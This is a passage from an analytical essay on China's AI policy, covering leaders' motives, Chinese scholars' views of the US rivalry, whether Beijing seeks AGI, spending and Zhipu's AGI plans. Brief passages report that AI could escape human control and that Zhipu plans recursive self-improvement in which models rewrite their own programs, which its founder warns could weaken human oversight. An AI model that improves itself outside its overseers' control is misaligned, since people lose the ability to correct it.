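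Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thinks Chen was telling Washington before a summit that Beijing would not treat AI safety as a shared mission (*New York Times*, quoted in World Journal). Chen did not mention the American calls for a slowdown published that week, and Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no sign that he had coordinated his timing with them. Gao may be right about Chen's outlook, but a minister who sees foreign AI as a threat can still want an agreement that limits it, just as governments have negotiated most arms control treaties with rivals they distrusted.

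### Which motives came before the restrictions?

Chinese leaders give four main reasons for wanting AI: economic growth, security against foreign denial, international standing and the protection of Party rule. All four were present before the United States restricted ZTE and Huawei:

| Motive | Before 2018 | October 2018 | April 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Main theme of the 2017 plan | New sources of growth | Upgrading old industries, creating new ones | AI as an "engine" of the world economy (Xi, July) |
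| Security against denial | Warning in 2006 that China cannot buy core technologies | Core technologies "in our own hands" | Self-reliance in the headline; chips and software | Entity lists and technology controls (Chen) |
| International standing | World leadership by 2030 | Initiative in global competition | Gaining the advantage; help for developing countries | New cooperation organisation (Xi, July) |
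| Party rule | Detecting changes in public mood | AI for public security | Little in the published summary | Hostile forces using AI against the Party (Chen) |

Of the motives for Chinese AI policy, economic growth has changed least. It was a motive before the restrictions and still is, because the economic problems behind it remain.

The fear that other countries would deny China technology grew most, though it was not new. In April 2016, two years before the US ban on sales to ZTE, Xi told a meeting on internet policy that dependence on others for core technologies was China's greatest hidden danger. In May 2018, six weeks after the ban, he told scientists that China could not get such technologies by asking, buying or begging. The 2006 programme had given a milder version of the same warning.

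Other officials took up the theme quickly. *Chokepoints* (2022), by CSET's Ben Murphy, describes a 2018 series in *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper under the science ministry, on 35 technologies that China depended on foreigners for. The Chinese word for "chokepoint", 卡脖子, means gripping someone by the neck. In October 2020 the Central Committee called self-reliance in science and technology a strategic support for national development. The language had hardened two years before the chip controls, which suggests that the ZTE and Huawei cases are more likely causes.

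Counting words can help to date such changes. VandeHei (2026, *Inside China's mind on AI*) reports that AI appears 52 times in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, about five times as often as in the previous plan, and that computing power has its own chapter. This shows that AI has become a higher priority, but most governments wrote more about AI after ChatGPT. A count of "self-reliance" or "chokepoint" would be better evidence of motives, provided the researcher used the same type of document each year and adjusted for its length. The researcher would also need to compare technologies that the United States had not restricted. If mentions of self-reliance rose equally in passages about farm machinery, for instance, the chip controls would be a poor explanation for the increase.

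In DigiChina's translation of the 2018 Politburo summary, the words "self-reliance" and "chips" do not appear, though Xi expresses the underlying idea. He uses both in CSET's translation of the 2025 summary. Two documents with different translators cannot establish a trend, but a reaction to American restrictions would produce a change in this direction.

Chinese leaders sought standing in a new way after the restrictions. In 2017 and 2018 they mostly wanted to be at the front in research and industry. By 2025 Xi also wanted China to help developing countries and shape international rules, and nearly 30 countries joined his new organisation in July 2026. Being shut out of American technology gave China a reason to look for partners elsewhere, but it also has products to sell and would probably have courted these countries anyway.

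When discussing Party rule, the 2017 planners and Xi in 2018 mainly described AI as a tool for governing. In 2026 Chen described it as a weapon that enemies could use against the government. New technology probably explains more of this change than American policy does, since the chatbots and convincing deepfakes that worry Chen barely existed in 2018.

### Ambition, or a state that feels behind?

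The Jamestown Foundation and the *Wall Street Journal* interpret such language differently. Jamestown takes Xi's call to gain the advantage as evidence that China seeks to control every layer of AI, from theory to chips. It sees China's efforts abroad as a way to increase its power, with cooperation partly a cover for that ambition.

A *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Mint (2026) describes a government preoccupied with catching up. Researchers at Chinese laboratories told the reporters they were months or more behind their American counterparts. When Anthropic released Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically, Beijing was alarmed and pressed Chinese companies to match it. Someone who accepts this account will see a fear of exclusion in both Xi's competitive language and his appeals for cooperation.

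The word "initiative", 主动权, fits either account. In *On Protracted War* (1938), Mao defined an army's initiative as its freedom of action. A stronger army can use it to attack, but a weaker one needs it to avoid destruction. When Xi asks China to gain the initiative in AI, he may want China to set the terms for others or to stop others from setting them for China.

A state that feels behind may race harder than a confident one and cut more corners on safety. But only a China driven by fear, as in Jervis's spiral model, would have less reason to hurry once it had caught up or the pressure had eased.

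One possible test is how China behaves in fields where it already leads. Tan cites the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which ranks China first for high-impact research in 69 of 74 critical technologies, though influential papers are not the same as industrial strength. China has used its dominance in rare earths to put pressure on other countries, and it is tightening its hold on other valuable technologies. This counts against the idea that Beijing would be content to share once it caught up. But several of its export controls followed American ones, and American officials had barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models a month before Chinese regulators reportedly discussed limits of their own. The best evidence would come from a field where China leads and the United States has imposed no restrictions.

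Leaked or declassified speeches would also help. If they showed leaders planning to dominate other countries through AI while publicly talking of sharing it, the case that the public statements are cover would be strong. If they were mostly about chips that China could not buy, the case that fear drives its leaders would be stronger. Spending is a rougher guide. Leaders who mainly feared being cut off from foreign technology would put most of their money into replacing restricted goods, while leaders who wanted dominance would also spend heavily on the most advanced models, even where they faced no foreign restriction.

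These tests work only if analysts are willing to accept evidence that they are wrong. Ole Holsti's studies of John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, show how someone can explain such evidence away. When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles suggested that the men might go to work making nuclear weapons instead. He had already decided that Soviet leaders acted in bad faith, so he took any friendly act as a sign of weakness or a trick. Someone today who dismisses every Chinese offer as propaganda makes the same mistake, as does someone who excuses every Chinese export control and military purchase as a response to Washington.

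One way to test an interpretation of what Chinese leaders say is to make a forecast from it before the outcome is known. Bishop called the April 2025 session "more bad news for Nvidia in China", and late that year officials reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. His forecast supports taking Xi literally about self-reliance in chips, but it doesn't show whether ambition or fear drives the policy, since either would make Xi want chips that Washington could not withhold.

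## How do Chinese international relations scholars see the competition?

Chinese leaders seldom say in public what they would do if American policy changed. Chinese scholars of international relations discuss the question more freely, and they disagree. Some think AI matters so much to national power that the two countries would compete whatever Washington did. Others blame American containment for turning ordinary competition into a security contest. Many write mainly about how the two countries can avoid disaster. Several articles in official English-language outlets say "race" is the wrong word.

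### Rivalry under any American policy

Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University is among China's best-known realists, scholars who explain what states do mainly by their relative power. *Bipolar Rivalry in the Early Digital Age* (Yan, 2020) dates the start of a two-power rivalry to 2019. Yan argues that competition in digital technology drives this rivalry, whereas ideology drove the Cold War. Digital technology gives a state new ways to protect its security, grow rich and win support abroad. If he is right, a great power that neglected it would fall behind in all three, however friendly its rivals were.

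Yan expects an "uneasy peace" between the two countries, with no direct war and few proxy wars, but with broken agreements, cyberattacks and technological decoupling. He thinks the two will remain the leading powers for at least two decades. In a talk summarised in the Belfer Center's *U.S.-China Bipolar Rivalry in the Digital Age*, he said that most other countries would hedge between them.

The article appeared after the ZTE and Huawei cases, so Yan may have been generalising from them. But he had already forecast a world of two leading powers in his 2013 book *Inertia of History*. That forecast was about national power in general, so it doesn't show that he foresaw a contest over AI.

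Other writers see AI itself as central to the competition. Shen Yujing and Dong Jimeng (2026), in *Frontier Model Gap Is Only 2.7%*, say that a country's place in future global competition depends directly on whether it takes the initiative in AI. Both work at the Chongyang Institute, a think tank at Renmin University in Beijing. A commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026), calls AI the "ultimate arena for great power competition", but says the two countries are competing in different ways. It says America is using its early start to dominate the most advanced technology, while China relies on its huge market and its factories to spread applications quickly.

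Di Dongsheng, also at Renmin, wants the state to use diplomatic pressure and other tools to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. He makes this case in *China's AI Strategy*, a 2025 essay translated by the newsletter Sinification. Its subtitle, "Encircling the Cities from the Countryside", borrows Mao's strategy of building strength in rural areas before attacking the cities. Di wants influence and markets, which China would want under any American policy.

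These arguments concern China's baseline drive, g in the earlier equation C = g + kU. When Chinese scholars call competition "inevitable", they are often explaining U, the amount of US lead-seeking, instead. Zhao Minghao (2019) reviewed the Chinese debate in *Is a New Cold War Inevitable?* and found that most observers thought strategic competition was inevitable because China was closing the gap in national power. On this view, the United States will try to hold China back as it catches up. This doesn't tell us how large g is, or whether China would make less effort if the United States unexpectedly left it alone.

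### Containment as the cause

Qiu Jing, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, combines the two explanations by treating the talk of values as a tool in a more basic struggle for power. In *US-China Values Competition in the Digital Age* (2023, in Chinese), she says that China's digital industries threaten America's leading position and offer other countries an alternative model. In her view, Washington has responded by accusing China of violating liberal values, which makes it easier to justify holding back Chinese technology. She expects technological protectionism to become normal and countries to divide into camps.

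Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai predicted in an August 2026 interview with the Chinese news site Guancha that more American pressure on Chinese AI models would backfire. Chinese companies are now mostly trying to catch up with closed American models. She argued that greater pressure would shift the contest to which country's open models the world builds on, though she conceded that Chinese models still trailed the best American ones. Her prediction is more about the direction of Chinese effort than the amount.

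Victor Gao, vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was blunter at a conference in Malaysia that September. According to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026), he accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" and said that China would never let any country dominate it. He too presented open-source models as China's answer.

If these scholars are right, the reaction effect is large. But they would have reason to tell Americans that pressure backfires even if it worked, because they want the pressure to stop. Their claim is more credible because some Americans without that motive agree. Ryan Hass, a contributor to Brookings' collection on US-China relations, accepts that China wanted self-reliance long before the chip controls, but thinks the controls increased the scale and speed of its campaign. The growth in orders to buy Chinese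 chips fits his view better than the size of the national chip funds does.

The containment argument also suggests that American concessions may not slow China down. Cai says that the last three US administrations have shared one basic premise about China. Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, describe sanctions as becoming more systematic. Chinese officials who believed that American hostility was bipartisan would treat a concession as temporary and use it to stock up on chips.

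### What military writers noticed

The most systematic evidence of a reaction to the United States comes from Chinese writing on military AI. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022, totalling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. They include every article in China's largest academic database whose title contains both "intelligent" and "military". The writers were mostly military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics.

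Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, and they named it more often than all other countries combined. The first, from 1988, described American computer systems that helped commanders make decisions and said that China should "have some sense of urgency" about studying them. Few others followed until 2015. Interest grew quickly after the Pentagon's Third Offset, AlphaGo's victories and the Obama administration's AI reports.

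The most cited and most downloaded article explained how AlphaGo worked and what it might mean for war. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, argued elsewhere that China could gradually catch up in older military technology, but a country that fell behind in AI might never recover, "because war may not give you time to catch up". A writer at a state electronics company warned that a backward country ends up controlled by others.

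These writers copied American concepts and terms, and mostly wrote about narrowing the gap with the United States rather than overtaking it. The study concludes that American progress caused anxiety and accelerated ambitious Chinese plans. That is plausible, but counting mentions cannot establish it, because officers in almost any country would study the strongest military first. Searching for titles about military AI also favours writers who think it important, and many of them worked for organisations that would receive more money if their superiors agreed.

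A 2022 article by Li Hao and Du Yanbo deserves extra weight because it went against those interests. They warned that armed forces that reformed themselves based on a vague idea of AI would get "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Such caution was rare in the sample.

The study describes a reaction to American military plans and to technical progress such as AlphaGo. Because it ends in 2022, it provides almost no evidence about the chip controls. A later sample could show whether references to chips and sanctions rose after October 2022.

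Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao's Chinese-language article *The Impact of US AI Armaments on China-US Strategic Stability* (2025) argues that American military AI increases the danger of a pre-emptive nuclear strike and could set off an arms race. It recommends that China respond by substantially improving its own AI-enabled forces while promoting international rules and looking for common ground with Washington. But the PLA had been under orders to prepare for AI in warfare since 2017, so the article may justify an existing policy more than it explains that policy's origins.

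### Living with the rivalry

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and founding chair of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), is the best-known Chinese advocate of cooperation on AI. In 2020 she and John Allen, a retired American general who then led Brookings, argued in the magazine *Noema* that China and the United States could reduce the risks of AI together. She has also published *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* in an international relations journal.

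Xiao Qian, vice-dean of Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, argues in China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) that advanced AI could escape human control, help people make biological weapons or destabilise a military crisis, and that no country can manage those dangers alone. Xiao concludes that the two leading AI powers have to discuss safety standards and ways to communicate in a crisis even while they compete. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) goes further and argues that growing rivalry makes such cooperation more important.

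Other scholars try to work out where cooperation is possible. In *Beyond Dualism* (2025), Qi Haotian of Peking University sorts uses of AI by how dangerous they are and how easily people can identify the danger. Military systems and critical infrastructure are high-risk, for example, while most commercial uses are not. A technical fault is usually easier to identify than a slow effect on society. Qi derives four kinds of relationship from these two features: regulation and control, joint development, racing, and cautious separation. Two countries can therefore race in one field and cooperate in another. They may also disagree about how dangerous a use is, in which case one will want safeguards that the other thinks unnecessary.

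Cai Cuihong's academic work is closer to this position than her interview suggests. In *Beyond the "Thucydides Trap"?*, she considers the theory that a rising power and an established one tend to drift into war. She says AI intensifies the old struggle for power by improving armies and economies, but also ties the rivals together through supply chains, shared dangers and an international community of engineers. She calls the result "symbiotic competition". She advises China to cooperate, help govern AI internationally and build up its own technology to gain a lasting advantage.

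That advice shows that support for coexistence implies little about restraint. Lu and Cai Yue likewise want joint work on AI risks but expect competition in basic research to continue. None of these scholars proposes that China spend less on AI if the United States does. Their work helps in judging whether Beijing might accept limits aimed at particular dangers, such as AI in nuclear command. It helps much less in judging how hard China would pursue AI on its own or how much it reacts to the United States.

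### Rejecting the word "race"

*Beijing Review*, a state magazine for foreign readers, published the fullest criticism of the race metaphor on 28 September 2026, three days after Xi ended a visit to Washington. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, Edemilson Paraná says that countries share research, supply chains and open-source software rather than developing AI in isolation. He also calls the language of a race "not politically neutral", because American companies use it to argue for data centres and lighter regulation. OpenAI, for instance, has said that the United States "can and must win".

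He argues that once both sides believe they are in a race, each assumes that any restraint will let the other move ahead. This is essentially the spiral model, applied to American restrictions and Chinese self-reliance. He does not measure how strong the effect is.

Paraná does not deny that the countries are rivals, and says AI has become too important to economies and national security for strategic competition to soften. He is a Brazilian sociologist, so the essay is better evidence of what a Chinese state magazine wanted foreigners to read than of what Chinese scholars think. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) makes a similar appeal in the American magazine *Fortune*. Babic and Wong work at the University of Hong Kong, outside the mainland institutions that advise Beijing most closely.

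Li Yan, who directs research on technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), raises a more useful objection because it concerns how China should compete. In a December 2025 article for China-US Focus, Li argued that the Manhattan Project succeeded under particular historical conditions, and that concentrating resources on one breakthrough does not suit AI. Someone who believed this could still want China to lead in AI, but would not recommend a crash programme to achieve it.

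In her *China Daily* article, Xiao also urges readers to look beyond the race, but then divides the world between two competing visions. One treats AI as a strategic asset and restricts access to it, while the other, which she associates with China, treats it as a public good. The race has become a contest over who will shape the rules, and her article is part of that contest.

Party members in China read a different account. In May 2026 *Qiushi* published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), an article on the frontier of AI and its "competitive landscape" by Yu Xiaohui, the head of a government research academy for telecommunications. The article repeats Xi's view that speeding up AI development is a "strategic question" for China. Yu is an official, not an international relations scholar, but the contrast suggests that readers of English-language state media see an incomplete version of the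 Chinese debate.

### Has anyone asked the experts?

There appears to be no published survey of a representative sample of Chinese international relations scholars on the AI rivalry. Zhao's claim about "most Chinese observers" is a judgement from reading their work. The study of 140 military articles counts publications, so it would give more weight to people who write often and leave out those who think the subject is overblown and don't write about it.

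The closest thing to a poll of these scholars is a survey of students. For *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 per cent took the opposite view. Some of these students may become officials, but their optimism doesn't show whether they want to beat the United States or how they would respond to its policies.

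### How much can scholars reveal about policy?

Most of these writers depend on the Chinese state in some way. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences answers to the State Council, and foreign analysts link CICIR to the Ministry of State Security. A national research grant funded Cai Cuihong's article on the Thucydides trap, and Ding and Jiang's work was part of a Shanghai government project on AI in American nuclear weapons. Scholars with such grants may reach their conclusions honestly, but the choice of topics produces more articles about dangers from the United States than about dangers from China.

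Censors tolerate some kinds of disagreement more than others. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* reports that Mei Hong, a computer scientist at Peking University, and other prominent figures have openly criticised the hype about large language models. Scholars can evidently say that the country is wasting money on AI. It would be much riskier to write that Xi had misread American intentions, or that China's military build-up had provoked the chip controls. Outsiders can therefore learn very little about how many scholars hold those views from the absence of such articles.

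Chinese scholars often write more candidly in Chinese than in English, but not always more harshly. Cai's idea of "symbiotic competition" appeared in Chinese, while Shen and Dong's claim that AI decides a country's global position first appeared in English in *China Daily*. Tone also depends on a piece's purpose. In Tracking People's Daily's *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*, Cai attacks the United States in very different terms from those of her academic article. Her attack appeared after the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026, which the newsletter's commentary treats as a sign that Beijing wants technological autonomy whatever the diplomatic mood.

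Scholars also comment on policy after leaders have made it. Wu Xinbo, who heads Fudan's Institute of International Studies, spoke to Global Times on the day Xi and Trump met in November 2026. He said the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China, and that officials should now carry out what the two presidents had agreed. His quoted remarks did not mention AI, although Washington had restricted Chinese companies' access to overseas computing power three days earlier. The remarks reveal little about what he might tell officials in private.

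It is hard to know whose advice reaches decision-makers. Fu Ying knows the foreign policy system from the inside, and Di reportedly has frequent exchanges with ministries. But ministries consult many people, and may invite a scholar to find arguments for decisions they have already made. Outsiders could better judge a scholar's influence by looking for distinctive proposals that appeared in the scholar's work before they appeared in official policy.

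Americans are especially likely to meet the scholars who favour cooperation. Tsinghua's CISS (2026) reports in *AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the United States* that it has held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI with Brookings since October 2019. Members of its AI project, including Xiao Qian, Qi Haotian and Lu Chuanying, wrote the report's chapters. These three all argue for coexistence, but they belong to the same network, so their agreement counts for less than if they had reached it separately.

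This kind of selection can badly distort impressions. Suppose half of Chinese scholars favour cooperation, and they are four times as likely as the rest to attend a dialogue with Americans. Four out of five of the scholars whom Americans met there would favour cooperation. The meetings can still be worthwhile, as the unofficial talks before the nuclear agreement in Lima showed, but they are a poor way to estimate what Chinese experts think.

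## Is China trying to reach artificial general intelligence first?

The case for a large American lead assumes that China might reach AGI or superintelligence first. In 2025 two American publications examined whether Beijing was trying to do so and reached opposite conclusions, though they used several of the same Chinese documents. ChinaTalk staged a debate on the question and judged that the sceptical side had won, especially on government policy. The Jamestown Foundation called the pursuit of AGI a "top-priority project" of the Communist Party. The Chinese documents mostly support the sceptics, although Jamestown is right that some Chinese institutions have pursued human-level AI for years.

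### One term, two meanings

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo met to discuss the economy. According to the official summary, it said China should attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, while fostering innovation and guarding against risks. ChinaTalk's debaters agree that China's top leaders had not used the term before. One of them, the Believer, argues that the leaders must have discussed human-level AI because everyone else was talking about it, but this is a guess, since the conversation was private.

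The published evidence favours the milder meaning. A couple of months later, a *People's Daily* article about the same meeting contrasted 通用 AI, which can do many kinds of task, with specialised AI. It said the general kind was still at an early stage. By that definition, ChatGPT was already a primitive example.

Local governments often use the term in the same way. Around the end of 2023, Inner Mongolia and Anhui each held a competition for innovative applications of 通用人工智能. More than 120 companies entered Inner Mongolia's, and more than 300 project teams entered Anhui's. Nobody could have entered an application of human-level AI, because no such system existed, yet Jamestown cites both competitions as signs of a drive for AGI. At a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry told officials to plan for both 通用 large models and models designed for particular industries. 通用 plainly means "general-purpose"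 here, but Jamestown concludes from the meeting that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy.

In other cases the term does mean AGI. The Beijing city government and the science ministry backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which opened in 2020 to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of a human being. BIGAI is Jamestown's best evidence. It is also evidence about whether China would pursue AGI regardless of what the United States did, because it predates ChatGPT and the chip controls.

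But BIGAI is pursuing AGI differently from American companies. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, who left a professorship in Los Angeles to run it, doubts that large language models will lead to general intelligence. He wants machines to learn from little data, as people do. If he is right, China might reach AGI without enormous data centres, but Beijing will have spent public money on a slower route if the American companies' approach proves correct.

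The city of Beijing used both meanings in measures it published in May 2023. It wanted researchers to explore "new paths" to AGI, including systems with robot bodies and systems modelled on the brain. It also wanted to apply 通用人工智能 to medicine, finance, city government and self-driving cars. Shanghai announced a similar research programme in April 2025. These programmes show that Chinese officials are willing to pay for research on human-level AI, but not that they are trying to reach it before the United States does.

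### The AI+ initiative

The State Council's guidelines for the AI+ initiative, published in August 2025, cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The guidelines set a target for more than 70 per cent of the relevant users to adopt new smart devices, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and similar applications by 2027, rising to more than 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035, China is meant to have become an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society". These targets measure how widely people use AI rather than how capable it is, so China could meet all of them with models well behind the best American ones.

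Jamestown nevertheless describes the targets as "AGI-linked". It quotes the guidelines on scientific foundation models, "AI-native enterprises" and selling agents as a service, but none of the quoted phrases contains the Chinese term for AGI.

Its better argument is that China does not have to choose between adoption and frontier research, because selling AI widely brings in money for research and better models are easier to sell. Some sceptics write as if the two were alternatives. In *China's AI Strategy* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute cites the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI, whose official headline called for an "application-oriented" approach. Jamestown treats the same session as tacit approval of AGI. Xi asked for both applications and advances in basic theory, but Rinehart does not quote the call for basic theory and Jamestown does not quote the headline.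 The official summary did not mention AGI.

China can want better AI models and wider use of them without trying to reach AGI first. Jamestown treats software for factories and research on human-level AI as parts of a single AGI strategy. On that basis, almost any Chinese AI policy would confirm its view, which makes the view hard to test.

Sceptics rely mostly on the lack of evidence for such an effort. In The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, found no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project. They say that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and consider today's methods a promising but probably inadequate route to it. They also say that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target. Sinolytics, a consultancy that advises foreign companies in China, agrees in *Chasing artificial general intelligence*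 (2025) that AGI is not an official national goal.

Some advisers are exceptions. Gao Wen, who runs the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was passing from "weak AI to strong AI". "Strong AI" is much harder to read as general-purpose AI. He also called AI the commanding height of great-power competition. ChinaTalk's Believer quotes him, and the Skeptic responds by discussing the industry ministry's small projects instead. Gao's article shows that someone with access to the leadership has made the case for AGI, but not that the leaders have accepted it.

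The 15th Five-Year Plan does not show that China's leaders have made AGI their goal. Brookings notes that the plan makes embodied AI, meaning robots, self-driving cars and other machines, a target industry. The Party's earlier proposals for the plan listed six future industries, including embodied AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion, but not AGI. The proposals also called for breakthroughs in the basic theory of AI and for full implementation of AI+. They combine research with adoption, as Jamestown says, but do not set AGI as the goal.

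### How much is China spending?

In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years. The chief executive of Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, helped chair the launch. ChinaTalk's Believer takes the programme as proof of commitment. But the programme includes loans, bonds, insurance and leasing, and covers robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as chips and models.

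| Spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China's AI programme | Five years from 2025 | $28 billion |
| Alibaba's cloud and AI plan | Three years from 2025 | $17 billion |
| Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, as planned in 2025 | Several years | $100 billion |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Planned for 2026 | $650 billion |

The two Chinese figures may overlap, since the bank could lend to companies that build data centres. Even added together, they come to about 7 per cent of what the four American companies planned to spend. Tom's Hardware later put the American total at about $725 billion. The *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance, which isn't in the table, planned to spend about $23 billion in 2026. Including it would still leave the Chinese total far below the American one.

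Part of the gap comes from the size of the companies. Alibaba's plan amounted to about 13 per cent of its annual revenue, while Amazon's capital spending in 2024, which included warehouses, was about 12 per cent of its revenue. By that measure, Alibaba was about as committed as Amazon at the time. The American companies then widened the gap. Amazon, Microsoft and Google spent a total of $206 billion in 2024, and with Meta they planned to spend more than three times as much in 2026.

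ChinaTalk's Skeptic also argued that Chinese investors did not believe in AGI. In early 2025 no major Chinese start-up with outside investors was worth more than $3.3 billion. That argument is out of date, because Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and by June its market value had passed HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion), nearly three times Baidu's. Zhipu still earns very little by American standards. Its model platform had annualized revenue of 1.7 billion yuan (about $240 million) in March 2026, while Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion in June.

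### Lack of will or lack of chips?

Low spending could mean that a company does not want AGI or that it cannot buy what it needs. Suppose one company wants 100,000 advanced chips and another wants 10,000, but neither can get more than 10,000. Both will own 10,000, and an outsider cannot tell which one wanted more until more chips become available.

ChinaTalk's Skeptic replies that China did have chips. The country added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them across small data centres, many of them underused. The Skeptic concludes that nobody with money believed in AGI strongly enough to bring the chips together.

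This is better evidence about the government than about the laboratories. DeepSeek could not take chips from Alibaba or a data centre in Guizhou, and combining different makes of chip in one training run is difficult. Only the state could have ordered the chips' owners to pool them, and it did not.

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 chip also suggests that it is not in a hurry to reach AGI. Brookings reports that when Washington relaxed its controls on the chip, Beijing limited imports to protect China's own chip industry. A government in a hurry would have let its laboratories buy as many as they could. Officials apparently put self-sufficiency ahead of speed, though they may also have feared that Washington would cut off the supply again.

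### What the laboratories want

The founders of several Chinese laboratories talk about AGI as openly as their American counterparts. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek says, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. But Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has said that nobody yet knows how to reach AGI, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee's company, 01.AI, has retreated from building its own foundation models.

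Alibaba's interest is openly commercial. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in early 2025 that AGI would be able to do more than 80 per cent of what people can do. He reasoned that because wages make up about half of the world's GDP, AGI would create the largest industry. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. He would have the same commercial reason to want both if the United States had never restricted chip exports.

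Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, has gone furthest in committing to AGI. On 11 July 2026 he told employees in a letter that Zhipu would spend two years on a "Touch High" plan, putting AGI research ahead of short-term profit. He wrote that "Anything short of the summit is failure", as translated in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"*. Tang sets an unusually high standard for AGI, which the Chinese text of his letter defines as the combined intelligence of all humanity, able to produce original ideas on the level of the theory of relativity. Many American researchers would call that superintelligence, which Tang treats as a step beyond AGI.

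Part of the plan is to let AI improve itself. Zhipu's models would write code, produce their own training data and learn by competing against one another. They could also rewrite their own programs inside a secure test environment, so that progress would no longer depend on how fast human engineers work. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that by November Tang was calling this process, recursive self-improvement, a critical path to AGI, while warning that it could weaken human oversight.

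Tang had reasons to sound ambitious. Three days before he sent the letter, the first group of early shareholders had become free to sell, and a bold plan might persuade them to keep their shares. He may also be unable to pay for everything he promised. The letter mentions spending around ten billion yuan just on understanding how models reach their decisions, about six times the platform's annualized revenue in March. Still, Zhipu trained a 130-billion-parameter model before ChatGPT came out, so its interest in large models is not just a response to the stock market.

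Of the Chinese laboratories, Zhipu probably comes closest to racing to AGI as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it. Tang wrote that whoever is first to raise the limits of machine intelligence will redefine what every industry can do. In June, Elon Musk guessed that Chinese models might match Anthropic's Fable early in 2027, and Tang replied that it would not take that long. But Zhipu also gives many of its models away, which helps competitors catch up.

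The state supports Zhipu without having adopted its goal. State funds have invested in the company, and Tang says that AI must serve national strategy, a phrase that many Chinese executives would use. If Zhipu succeeded, however, Beijing could take control of what it had built and end up with AGI first, even if it had never planned to race.

### The response to Mythos

ChinaTalk's editors said in 2025 that they would change their minds if the government or major investors radically centralized resources and changed their tone. The tone changed in 2026, mainly because of Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic announced in April but withheld from general release because of how well it finds security flaws.

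Chinese officials feared that the United States could use Mythos as a weapon and asked why Anthropic would not let China have it for normal purposes, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, a Bloomberg report from August. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* quotes Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, arguing that China should build its own equivalent. In August Zhipu said it had matched Mythos, which Beijing had been pressing Chinese companies to do, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article in Mint. The lag in cyber capabilities that Epoch AI found in October makes Zhipu's claim doubtful.

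Beijing could push its companies towards the frontier for defensive reasons, without anyone deciding that China should get to AGI first. It might want a model like Mythos only to find the holes in its own networks before someone else does. Mythos is a frontier model with many uses, so a company that wants to match it has to improve at programming and long, independent tasks in general. Tang sees these same abilities as steps towards AGI.

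There is still no public evidence of the centralization ChinaTalk was looking for. The reports describe officials pressing companies to do better, but they don't describe a national laboratory or an order to pool chips.

### Keeping models and people at home

Rendall and colleagues argued that China lacked the secrecy of a nuclear arms race. That argument became weaker during 2026:

| 2026 | China | United States |
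|---|---|---|
| April | | Anthropic announces Mythos |
| May | Bloomberg reports travel limits on leading AI staff at private companies | |
| June | Officials begin talks on restricting foreign access to top models | Government bars foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos |
| September | Bloomberg reports that travel limits now cover some families | |
| October | Draft export ban on AI that can attack important networks | |

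The travel rules require certain founders, researchers and executives to get official approval before going abroad. They are unusual because they apply to private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people by their importance to the country rather than by seniority. Some spouses and children have since needed permission even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

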